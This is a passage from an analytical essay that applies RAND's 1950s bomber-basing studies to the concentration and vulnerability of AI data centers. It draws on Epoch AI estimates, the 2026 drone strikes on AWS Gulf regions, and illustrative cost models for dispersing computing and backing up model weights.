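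RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious by staying at or below the official figures. American intelligence had been late to foresee the Soviet atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the Bear bomber, so the analysts expected any new errors to be underestimates too. But the Soviet missile force they assumed for 1961 was at least ten times too large.

In his 1968 letter, Wohlstetter said that the results "in no way depended on a 'missile gap'", because bombers alone could have destroyed the force planned for 1961. But the bomber attacks that R-290 modeled for that year needed 300 or 500 heavy bombers, which the Soviet Union did not have either. He gave a better defense in a note from about 1960, also in Zarate and Sokolski, where he objected to the word "gap" because it suggested a short period of danger followed by safety. He expected the problem to last and in some ways to get harder.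 By the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

The first stage of R-290's program was inexpensive, so a mistake about the date would have cost little then, but far more if the Air Force had gone on to build shelters for its B-47s. SAC retired its last B-47 bombers in 1966.

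## How concentrated is AI computing, and what have attacks on data centers shown?

RAND could find out how many bombers SAC had and where it parked them. Nobody has as complete a count of AI computing, because the companies that own it publish only some of the details. The most complete public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of each site from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. These estimates suggest that even the largest site holds only a few percent of the world's AI computing, although one site can hold a much larger share of the computing a single developer depends on.

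### The largest sites

Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, the electricity their computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. In September 2026 the largest operating site was Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, at an estimated 946 megawatts. By early November a campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

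These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is well within that margin. It is much clearer that the sites are growing. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and New Carlisle about 1,925. Three more sites, including Colossus 2, should exceed 1,500 megawatts by then.

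### How much one site holds

Chips differ in speed, so electrical power alone does not show how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI also converts each site's chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing. According to Epoch, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, so at that pace it would have reached roughly 650,000 by the end of March 2026.

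*Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch analysis, estimates that the world total at that date was about 20.2 million. The largest site would therefore have held about 3 percent of the world's AI computing. All the sites Epoch tracked together held 26 percent. The other 74 percent was at sites Epoch had not identified, most of which are probably smaller because Epoch looks for the largest sites first.

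SAC planned to have about 1,600 B-47s in 1956, nearly all of them based on some 30 American airfields until war broke out. An average field would have held 53 bombers, or about 3 percent of the force. By this rough measure, the world's largest AI site holds about the same share of AI computing as an average SAC base would have held of the B-47 force, and most AI sites hold far less.

But SAC was one organization with one task, while the world's AI computing belongs to competing companies in many countries. An attacker with a grievance against one company or country would care about how much of that target's computing a site holds. Anthropic used significantly less computing at the end of 2025 than OpenAI, which used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. New Carlisle already had about 300,000 in June 2025. If Anthropic used all of them, that campus supplied more than a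 sixth of its computing, at least five times the share of an average SAC base.

Developers also share sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, an older SpaceX site, and several developers as users of Colossus 2. Sharing gives Anthropic an alternative to New Carlisle, but damage to one site could set back several competitors.

Ownership of AI computing is more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These five companies therefore decide where most of the chips go, but each has many sites, so their combined share is a poor measure of how much one attack could destroy.

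### What a site costs and how long it takes to replace

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the cost of a large AI site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compared the investment firm Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion. It reported that Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was probably based on later, more expensive chips.

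At Epoch's price, New Carlisle's present capacity is worth about $46 billion. At RAND's price of $9.8 million each, the 53 bombers on an average SAC base would have cost about $520 million. Consumer prices have risen roughly twelvefold since then, so that is a little over $6 billion in today's money. New Carlisle therefore holds about seven times as much value as the bombers on a SAC base did, though its share of the whole is similar.

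The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is only a rough guide to how long replacing one would take. An owner rebuilding on the same land might still have the roads, permits and grid connection, but would have to join the queue for equipment that the original builder could order long before it was needed.

Power may be the hardest part to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that how quickly a project gets electricity affects its returns much more than the price of energy does, because permits and grid connections can take a long time. A company that lost a campus might be able to buy new chips but lack the power to run them.

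A site can also stop working while its chips are intact, because it depends on local power, water and data links, as Vogt and Kollars point out in their Modern War Institute article. SAC's bombers depended on their bases in much the same way. Batteries and backup generators can cover a power outage, but the site still needs cooling and a network connection. Some of the largest projects will have their own power stations. One proposed campus in rural Utah would cover 40,000 acres and have a nine-gigawatt gas plant with a dedicated pipeline. That would free it from the public grid but put the power plant and the computers on the same site.

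### How a cloud region is supposed to survive a failure

Military attacks on large commercial data centers were almost unknown before the war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The main target of such attacks during the war was Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, which rents computing and storage to banks, other companies and governments.

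AWS divides its network into regions, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Bahrain, and each region into "availability zones". Each zone has one or more data centers, physically separate from those in other zones, so that a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones back one another up, but customers are responsible for keeping their own copies farther away.

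The design works well when failures are independent. Suppose each zone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of action on any given day. If zones fail independently, the chance that at least two of a region's three zones are out on the same day is about 3 in a million. An accidental fire in one data center doesn't make a fire in another more likely, but an enemy who has just hit one may well try to hit the next, which makes 3 in a million far too low. RAND had made much the same objection to official war games.

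### The March strikes

The first UAE zone failed on the afternoon of March 1, local time. AWS (2026) at first reported a "localized power issue". About five hours later it said that objects had struck the data center and started a fire, and that the fire department had shut off power to the building, including its generators. Most AWS services moved their traffic to the region's other two zones. Customers who ran their applications in more than one zone were not affected, and AWS advised the others to move to another zone or region.

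About 17 hours after the first failure, a second UAE zone and one zone in Bahrain lost power. It was the morning of March 2 in the Gulf but still March 1 on the American west coast, which may be why some accounts date all three strikes to March 1. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed close to one of its facilities in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and in some cases water from firefighting caused further damage.

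The losses came 17 hours apart, although TeleGeography describes them as simultaneous. A customer who moved to a neighboring zone in between, as advised, had a one in two chance of choosing the zone that failed next. The bombers that fled the first wave in RAND's 1961 exercise faced the same danger.

Programs already running in the third UAE zone continued at first, but the zone could not take over the work of the other two, and customers could not start new programs anywhere in the region. AWS had designed S3, its file storage service, to survive the complete loss of one zone, and S3 worked normally after the first strike. After the second, attempts to save or retrieve files often failed. By March 3 customers could again save and retrieve new files, but AWS could not restore full access to older ones without repairing the buildings.

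In both regions, the services AWS listed as affected included Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build and train them.

Observers disagreed about how serious the effects were. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding's commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, called the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, affecting everything from banking to consumer services. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) described the disruption as localized and limited. The difference depends largely on whether the disruption is judged regionally or globally. Earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world, whereas these strikes mainly affected people and companies that depended on the two Gulf regions.

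### From a few hours to several months

AWS's own estimates of the repair time grew quickly.

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | One zone down, recovery several hours away | Operating normally |
| March 2 | Two zones down, recovery at least a day away | One zone down, recovery at least a day away |
| April 30 | Unable to support customers reliably, repairs to take several months | Unavailable, repairs to take several months |
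| September 15 | Data held only in the first zone hit is beyond recovery | Data held only in this region is beyond recovery |

The Bahrain region became unavailable after a second zone failed in April. AWS wrote that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". It expected to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. In September, AWS was still trying to recover data from the second zone in the UAE. By then it also listed the third zone there, which had kept running in March, as affected.

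These repair times do not show how quickly AWS could have rebuilt in peacetime, because its staff were working in a war zone, where a repaired building could be hit again. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since Amazon had committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

Moving customers' work to other regions was much more effective than repairing buildings. From March 2, AWS urged its Gulf customers to copy their data and move their work to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia. Most customers in Bahrain did so in the weeks between the first zone's failure and the second's. Most UAE customers also restarted elsewhere, using backups or whatever data they could still reach. The customers who permanently lost data had kept their only copies in the affected zones.

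The first strike on Bahrain therefore served as a warning of the second. Customers had weeks to react, whereas SAC expected only minutes or hours. They could copy their data and programs elsewhere over a network, but the buildings and chips stayed where they were.

### Later strikes and the Oracle building

On March 11 a strike also hit a data center in Tehran. The center was linked to Bank Sepah and held salary records for the Iranian army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. CSIS reports that the strike disrupted their pay. The same day, an IRGC-affiliated news outlet published a list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE that it called legitimate targets. Five belonged to AWS, and the rest to Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle.

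On March 31 the IRGC threatened eighteen companies by name. According to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, twelve were large American technology companies: Nvidia, Intel, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Palantir, Apple, Meta, Cisco, Dell and HP. The other six were JP Morgan, Boeing, Tesla, General Electric, Spire Solution and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. Vogt and Kollars include AWS, but Amazon is not on the list, even though Iran had already hit Amazon's data centers and would soon claim another strike.

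The next day Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack. The *Financial Times* reported that the attack had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, according to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports*. On April 2 the IRGC claimed to have struck Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026).

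The claim about Oracle is doubtful. Dubai's government media office denied the same evening that anyone had targeted an Oracle data center, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in conflicts. On April 4 the media office announced that debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the front of an Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district, without injuring anyone. Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026) describes the building as housing Oracle's office and the damage as limited. Vogt and Kollars write that an attack damaged an Oracle data center. Dubai's government had reason to play down the attack and the IRGC had reason to exaggerate it, but the public evidence supports only minor damage to an office building.

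### What Iran was trying to do

The IRGC justified the threats by accusing American technology and AI companies of being "the main element in designing and tracking assassination targets", in the translation printed in Novara Media's *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms* (2026). It wrote that the companies should expect to lose some of their facilities for every further assassination in Iran.

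Vogt and Kollars think Iran hit data centers for a broader purpose, to punish important American companies and the local organizations that used them, and to threaten more attacks if it did not get what it wanted. Most of the known effects were on banks, payment services and other civilian customers, which fits this explanation better than an attempt to disable particular military systems. The two explanations are compatible, because a government can believe a company is helping its enemy and also want to make an example of it.

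Neither purpose required Iran to slow anyone's AI research. The sites it hit were general cloud data centers, and no published account reports that any of them was training a leading model. The attacks show that a government at war will strike commercial data centers to harm its opponents. They don't show whether a government would attack in peacetime to stop a rival's AI project.

### Would a training site fare any better?

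Most of the Gulf customers recovered because their work came in small pieces that could run almost anywhere. A bank's payment system needs a tiny fraction of AWS's computing capacity, and AWS had room for it in regions on other continents. But spare capacity was tight near the damage. On the first day, when only one zone was down, AWS warned that customers might have to wait longer for new machines in the other two zones or accept a different type.

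A large training run is much harder to move. It needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together, and the few sites in the world that big are usually full of other work. If New Carlisle stopped operating, Anthropic could restart a training run from a checkpoint stored elsewhere, but only after finding a comparable block of chips and interrupting the work already running on them. Inference would be easier to move because it consists of many separate requests, though a developer that lost a sixth of its computing might have to ration its service.

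The permanent loss of data in the Gulf also shows why a developer needs to keep checkpoints in more than one region. Copying them costs little compared with retraining the model, though each extra copy is another one somebody could steal.

Unlike the Gulf sites, most of the large AI sites that Epoch tracks are in the United States, thousands of miles from Iran. Vogt and Kollars expect this distance to protect them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks, though they also want planners to consider sabotage and cyberattacks. Data centers cannot leave on warning, as SAC's bombers could, so distance protects them only by making an attack harder to carry out and more dangerous for the attacker.

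## Can the 1954 method be applied to AI computing?

Most of the 1954 method can be applied to AI computing. An analyst can describe several complete ways of arranging the computing, give each the same budget, expose each to attacks of different sizes, and count what still works afterward. Deciding what the computing is for is harder. SAC needed its bombers for one campaign that might never come, whereas a data center does useful work every day. The layout that would best survive a war may do less of that work in peacetime.

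### What to count and what to compare

The equivalent of RAND's measure is the useful computing that survives an attack for each dollar spent on the whole system, including chips, buildings, power supply, spare parts and protection. Surviving chips are useful only if they have electricity, cooling and a network connection, and if their owner still has a copy of the model they were supposed to run. The more obvious measure, the peacetime cost of each unit of computing, ignores attack and favors a very large campus wherever power is cheapest and quickest to get. Air Force builders made a similar mistake when they saved concrete by parking bombers close together.

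Wohlstetter's team found its best option by separating the jobs that a base did. An AI campus also combines several jobs, since it trains models, runs experiments, answers users, and stores weights and data. The stored files are easy to move, but the chips make up most of the cost and have to stay somewhere with a great deal of electric power.

A study would need to compare at least four systems:

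- one large campus
- several campuses with links fast enough to train one model together
- several campuses that each do separate work
- one main campus, with a contract to use other companies' chips in an emergency

### What location costs

R-266 built its comparison on four distances. Three have fairly close counterparts for computing, and access to power takes the place of the fourth.

| Distance in R-266 | Counterpart for computing | Effect on the choice of site |
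|---|---|---|
| From base to targets | Network links to users and to other campuses | Favors sites near users for inference, and chips close together for training |
| From base to entry points through Soviet defenses | Access to power | Limits large campuses to places with a strong grid or their own power station |
| From base to source of supply | Supply and repair | Favors places with skilled workers, spare transformers and replacement chips |
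| From base to enemy airfields | Exposure to attackers | Favors sites that are hard to reach and under a friendly government |

Wohlstetter and colleagues also separated "location costs", which depend on a base's position relative to targets, supplies and enemies, from "locality costs", which depend on the site itself, such as its weather, terrain and local builders. They concentrated on location costs because these differed most between the systems they compared. For computing, locality costs may matter more. According to Brookings, the United States is among the fastest countries in the world at getting power to data centers, yet a connection can still take years in some areas. Some counties have stopped approving new data centers, and several state legislatures are considering similar bans. A developer can avoid the wait for the grid by building its own power station, but must then compete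 for gas and turbines.

The exposure of a campus abroad depends on its host country as well as its distance from an enemy's airfields. The host's laws may let its government demand data or change how the site operates. Brookings warns that the host could also use its control over the campus as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. An analyst would find it much harder to put a price on this kind of pressure than on a substation.

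The central trade-off in 1954 was that a base nearer the targets was also nearer the enemy. This trade-off is weaker for computing. A developer can train a model far from any enemy, and even far from its own users, so it may find good power and safety in the same place. Inference for customers in a dangerous region is more like SAC's problem, as the Gulf strikes showed. For training, the main trade-off is that keeping the chips together is efficient but spreading them out is safer.

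### One campus or five

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose a budget buys one campus that provides 100 units of computing. The same budget could buy five smaller campuses, but each unit would cost 15 percent more because the owner would have to duplicate substations, staff and security, so the budget would buy only 87 units. Another 10 percent would be wasted because the links between campuses are slower than those inside one building. The five campuses would therefore provide about 78 units, or nearly 16 each.

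Each hit has a 0.7 chance of disabling the campus it lands on, whatever the campus's size, and the hits are independent. The attacker spreads the hits evenly over the campuses, which is the best choice because a second hit on a campus is wasted if the first has already disabled it.

After n hits, the single campus has on average 100 × 0.3^n units left. One hit on the five campuses leaves four untouched and cuts the fifth's expected output to 30 percent, for a total of 67 units. Five hits, one on each campus, leave 0.3 × 78, or 23 units. Ten hits, two on each, leave 0.09 × 78, or 7 units.

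If an attack is certain, the five campuses are better in every case. R-266 made that assumption, since all its campaigns took place during a war. But if no attack comes, the owner of the five campuses has given up 21.7 units for nothing. Let q be the chance of an attack and G the additional computing that the five campuses keep after one. Dispersal is worth its cost when

q > 21.7/(21.7 + G)

| Hits | One campus keeps | Five campuses keep | G | Dispersal is worth its cost if the chance of attack exceeds |
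|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30 | 67 | 37 | 37 percent |
| 5 | 0.2 | 23 | 23 | 48 percent |
| 10 | almost 0 | 7 | 7 | 76 percent |

These are high probabilities for a site in a country at peace. Ground refueling was cheapest under both attacks RAND considered, but here the best layout depends on whether there is a war, so choosing one requires a forecast of how likely war is.

The 15 percent cost penalty for dispersal may be too high. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. They should cost about the same at any site, so the remaining items would have to cost nearly 40 percent more to raise the total by 15 percent. The 10 percent loss to slower links would also disappear if each campus answered users' requests separately. Without that loss, the five campuses provide 87 units in peacetime, and the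 thresholds fall to 23, 34 and 63 percent.

### When bigger attacks make dispersal less useful

In the example, dispersal saves less computing as the attack grows, because a large enough attack reaches every campus. RAND saw the same pattern with bombers. In R-290, the gain from spreading SAC over 126 bases disappeared against a somewhat stronger raid. R-266 had already found that overseas operating bases did increasingly worse than home bases as the Soviet Union committed more and better weapons. Spreading bombers over many fields abroad did not save them once the Soviet Union had a bomb for each field.

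The pattern depends on how likely each hit is to disable a campus. Suppose that probability is 0.3 instead of 0.7, and everything else stays the same.

| Hits | Threshold if each hit disables a campus with probability 0.7 | Threshold if the probability is 0.3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37 percent | 86 percent |
| 5 | 48 percent | 36 percent |
| 10 | 76 percent | 38 percent |
| 20 | 97 percent | 54 percent |

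With weaker hits, dispersal is hardly worth paying for if the attacker lands only one. The large campus keeps 70 units on average, and the five small ones together keep 74. After five hits, the large campus keeps only 17 units while the small ones keep 55, because the attacker has probably disabled the large campus by then but has missed or only lightly damaged most of the small ones. The advantage shrinks again once the attack is large enough to wear down all five. Dispersal is most useful against an attack that can overwhelm one campus but not several, and an analyst needs to know roughly how large that attack is. There have been too few strikes in the Gulf to show how likely a hit is to disable a large AI campus.

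The example also assumes that damage to one campus does not affect the others. If all five draw power through the same substation, an attacker may need to hit only the substation. The owner would then have paid for five sites that still have much of the vulnerability of a single site. RAND's analysts assumed the enemy would look for such weaknesses, and a serious computing study would have to do the same.

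### One wartime task and many daily ones

R-266 could use a single measure because it gave the bombers a single task, destroying Soviet industry. Average computing isn't tied to one task, and the answer depends on what the computing is used for.

Suppose a hospital network's software needs 15 units to keep running, so one of the five campuses is enough. After five hits in the original example, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of them still works, compared with 0.2 percent for the single campus. Both layouts can easily run the software in peacetime, so the hospitals lose nothing from dispersal. Now suppose a developer needs 50 units working together to train a model. Four of the five campuses would have to survive, and the chance of that after five hits is only 3 percent. Dispersal hardly helps the training run in that case, although it does help after one hit, when four campuses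 are certain to remain.

The average does not show this difference. A planner who wanted to protect essential services could disperse only the computing those services need and leave the rest on a large campus.

It is unclear how much computing goes to each use. Brookings reports that developers seem to spend a growing share on inference and research rather than training, but its sources disagree. The International Energy Agency describes a decisive shift in energy use toward inference. In a 2025 report, the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI considered the trend unclear, because higher demand might also lead developers to train larger models.

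The timing of an attack also matters more for a campus, which produces results from the day it opens, than for a bomber, whose value lay mostly in what it could do on the day war began. If an attack comes halfway through the owner's planning period, both layouts have already done half their peacetime work, and the single campus has produced more than the dispersed sites. The thresholds in the original example then double. Dispersal is worthwhile against one hit only if the chance of attack is above 74 percent, and against five hits only if it is above 97 percent. Against ten hits it is not worthwhile at all. Quick repairs would raise the thresholds further by reducing the output lost to each hit.

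Owners still have reason to consider attack, because average output over several years gives little weight to a short emergency in which a hospital or an army might badly need a particular service. Someone has to decide how much more a unit of computing is worth during such an emergency, and R-266 has no method for doing so.

### How quickly a smaller fleet could do the old work

When the Air Force lost a bomber in 1956, it lost that bomber's capability until it replaced the plane, and the price of a replacement did not fall tenfold in a year. AI developers, by contrast, keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring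 75 percent on one science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

If the computing needed for a given task falls 13-fold a year, it drops to a tenth in about 11 months. An owner left with a tenth of its computing after an attack could then do as much of the same work as before. How long this recovery takes depends on which rate applies.

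| What becomes cheaper | Yearly fall | Time to fall to a tenth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reaching a benchmark score for the first time or soon after | 75-fold | 6 months |
| Reaching a benchmark score, on average | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Training a model of a given capability | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Reaching a benchmark score two years after a model first did so | 4.7-fold | 18 months |

The training figure comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates how much less computing power developers need each year to train an equally capable model. The other figures come from Roodman and Bye, who caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

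The 11-month figure is probably too optimistic for a damaged fleet. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes this to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Competition lowers prices without making the surviving chips do more, and better hardware helps only an owner who can buy it. The training figure is a safer guide in this respect because it measures computing instead of money.

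Falling costs are also too slow to help in a short war. After two months, the length of RAND's campaign, a 13-fold yearly improvement would let the surviving tenth do about 15 percent of the old work. Falling costs also don't help an owner keep up with rivals, who benefit from the same improvements and continue to add chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If one of two equal companies lost nine-tenths of its computing, its rival would have ten times as much. If the damaged company did not rebuild and its rival grew at that rate, the rival would have about 24 times as much after eleven months.

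Falling costs therefore limit how long an attack can deprive people of a service they already had, but they are much less help to a company or country trying to stay ahead.

### Algorithms still need computing

Better algorithms may make the largest campuses less important for training than their size suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks the amount of computing used in training is an insufficient guide to what a model can do. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which he attributes to rapid algorithmic progress.

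An H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. At 40 percent of that rate, 30,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. The New Carlisle campus had about ten times as many H100-equivalents in June 2025. A developer that lost a campus of that size might still be able to train a leading model at a much smaller site, if it had already worked out how to do so.

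A developer might not have to start again if a copy of its pretrained model survived. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. Kaplan reported that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet performed almost identically at the end of pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The developer could keep improving the surviving copy without repeating pretraining, although reinforcement learning also takes computing.

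Working out how to train a better model is more demanding. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he still describes computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

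(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a developer keeps all its researchers but only a tenth of its research computing, the second term falls to 0.1^0.45, or about 0.35, so its software would improve at roughly a third of the former speed. If it had to make all its own discoveries, the 15 months in the table above would become more than three and a half years. The delay would be shorter if it could learn from other developers, and longer if AI systems did part of the research, since those systems would also be short of chips. The exponents are rough assumptions, but an attack on computing would clearly also slow the progress that would otherwise make up for the loss.

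### Who would do the analysis

The Air Staff asked for the original study, gave RAND information about the force, and could act on the findings. No single body is in that position for AI computing. The largest owners are competing private companies, and each knows its own sites much better than anyone else's.

Divided ownership changes the result as well as access to information. Suppose five companies each own one 100-unit campus, all in different places. If one campus takes a hit with a 0.7 chance of destroying it, its owner loses 70 units on average, or 70 percent of its computing. The country loses 70 of its 500 units, or 14 percent, the same share that one hit took from the five dispersed campuses. From the government's point of view, competition has already dispersed the computing at no extra cost. The government might gain more from an agreement to share chips in an emergency than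 from asking each company to build more sites.

The country gets this benefit only if the companies choose different places. If all five go to the region with the quickest access to power, they may depend on the same grid or gas pipeline. Each company could have a sensible plan without realizing that the others had chosen the same region.

The companies also have less reason than the country to pay for protection. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. With the example's invented penalties, it would have to spend 28 percent more, or about $11 billion a year, to get the same peacetime output from dispersed campuses. RAND's whole protective program in 1956 would have added about 5 percent to the cost of SAC and its defense. A company that alone paid extra for dispersal would have less money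 for research than its rivals, while customers and the country would get part of the benefit. The company that uses a campus also may not decide how it is built. Amazon built New Carlisle, but Anthropic depends on it.

A large company that owns its sites has one advantage over the Air Force, whose bases and aircraft Congress reviewed separately. The company can decide on land, power, buildings and chips together, and can accept a more expensive building if it protects the equipment inside.

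An analyst would also have to work faster than RAND did. R-266 took nearly three years, and by the time it appeared, the Air Force had changed its plans so much that the report called its starting point the "formerly programmed" system. If the largest AI site keeps doubling in size every seven months, it will grow more than 25-fold in that time. A study of today's layout would be out of date long before anyone could act on it, so the analyst would have to compare rules for choosing future sites.

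Brookings has begun work on part of the problem. In August 2026 it announced a nine-month series of papers comparing the risks of placing different kinds of AI work in different countries. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports the project, much as the Air Force paid for RAND's study. But the Air Force owned the bombers RAND studied and could order them moved, while Google controls only its own sites.

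## Which protective measures carry over to data centers?

RAND's program relied partly on bombers being able to leave their bases. A data center can't move, so its owner has to get the same protection some other way or do without it. Copying data and stocking spare equipment carry over well, and dispersal carries over with some new drawbacks. Hardening works against drones and other small weapons but not against large, accurate missiles. A large site is almost impossible to hide.

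### Copying instead of evacuating

Operators can move data elsewhere even though they can't move the chips, as CSIS points out in its commentary on the Gulf strikes. Ukraine has moved important data to cloud sites inside and outside the country.

A developer can protect model weights in the same way. It can make the copies long before an attack, so it does not need the advance warning that occupied much of R-290. The files are also small relative to their value. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The developer could send that to another region in under half an hour over an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second. A training checkpoint is several times larger, but the developer could still send one every few hours.

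A copy of a model preserves the results of months of computing, but it is useless without chips to run it on. The bombers that escaped in RAND's 1961 exercise were similarly useless because they had no bombs or mechanics.

Each copy of the weights also gives thieves another target. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services and insiders among the possible thieves, and warns that stolen weights could speed up a rival's progress. To illustrate with invented numbers how the risks of destruction and theft change as the developer adds copies, suppose each storage site has a 10 percent chance of destruction and a 1 percent chance of theft, and that these events are independent.

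| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 3 percent |
| 5 | 0.001 percent | 4.9 percent |

A second copy of the model removes most of the danger of loss, while copies beyond the third mainly add to the risk of theft. Encrypting the backups and keeping the keys elsewhere reduces that risk, although a site that runs the model must be able to decrypt it. The sites also need to be far enough apart that the same war is unlikely to reach all of them.

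### Hiding and decoys

In the 1954 plan, bombers were hard to catch at a refueling base because they stopped there only briefly and at irregular times. A large data center, by contrast, runs day and night for years. Its owner has to apply for permits and a power connection, and anyone can buy satellite images of the site.

Decoys are expensive for the same reason. To fool an attacker for long, a dummy campus would need a real building and a real power connection. Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* cites an estimate by the property company JLL of roughly $12 million per megawatt for land, power and building, without chips. At that rate, a one-gigawatt decoy would cost about $12 billion, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's $44 billion estimate for a working campus.

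An owner can still hide what the chips are doing. If a developer can move a training run from one campus to another, an attacker who wants to stop that run may not know where to strike. This doesn't help against an attacker who just wants to destroy computing capacity, since any large campus would be a suitable target.

### Training across distant sites

The five-campus example assumed that splitting a training run among the campuses would waste 10 percent of the computing, but recent work suggests the loss could be smaller.

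Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips in one building. It trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). Each building worked on a different share of the training data, and the buildings combined their results after every step. Only about 11 percent of the network traffic passed between buildings. Meta now expects to need sites that may be more than 200 kilometers apart, because no single location can supply enough power. To test such distances, Li and colleagues used spools of optical fiber up to 500 kilometers long. Across their tests and simulations, rearranging the work to suit the network made training up to 65 percent faster than with Meta's existing arrangement.

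Other companies have connected sites farther apart than that. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can work on one job. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* gives the distance between them as roughly 700 miles.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger network, in which 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, share a 10-gigawatt training run. After every five seconds or so of processing data, the sites would spend up to a quarter of a second combining their results, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The paper estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

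If the loss in the five-campus example is 5 percent instead of 10, dispersal becomes worthwhile against a single hit when the chance of attack exceeds 30 percent, down from 37.

Although dispersing a training run costs little, it makes interruptions more common. In ordinary training, every site must finish a step before any of them can start the next, so a failure at one site stops them all. If each site independently has a 1 percent chance of being out of action on a given day, a run across 23 sites has about a 21 percent chance of being interrupted that day, compared with 1 percent for a run at one site. Each interruption is less serious, however, because the owner could restart with the other 22 sites and lose only 4 percent of the computing.

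*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method for training a model so that one failure doesn't stop the rest of the chips. The method divides the chips into groups, and each group trains its own full copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, combines them and sends the result back. A group that drops out can catch up later.

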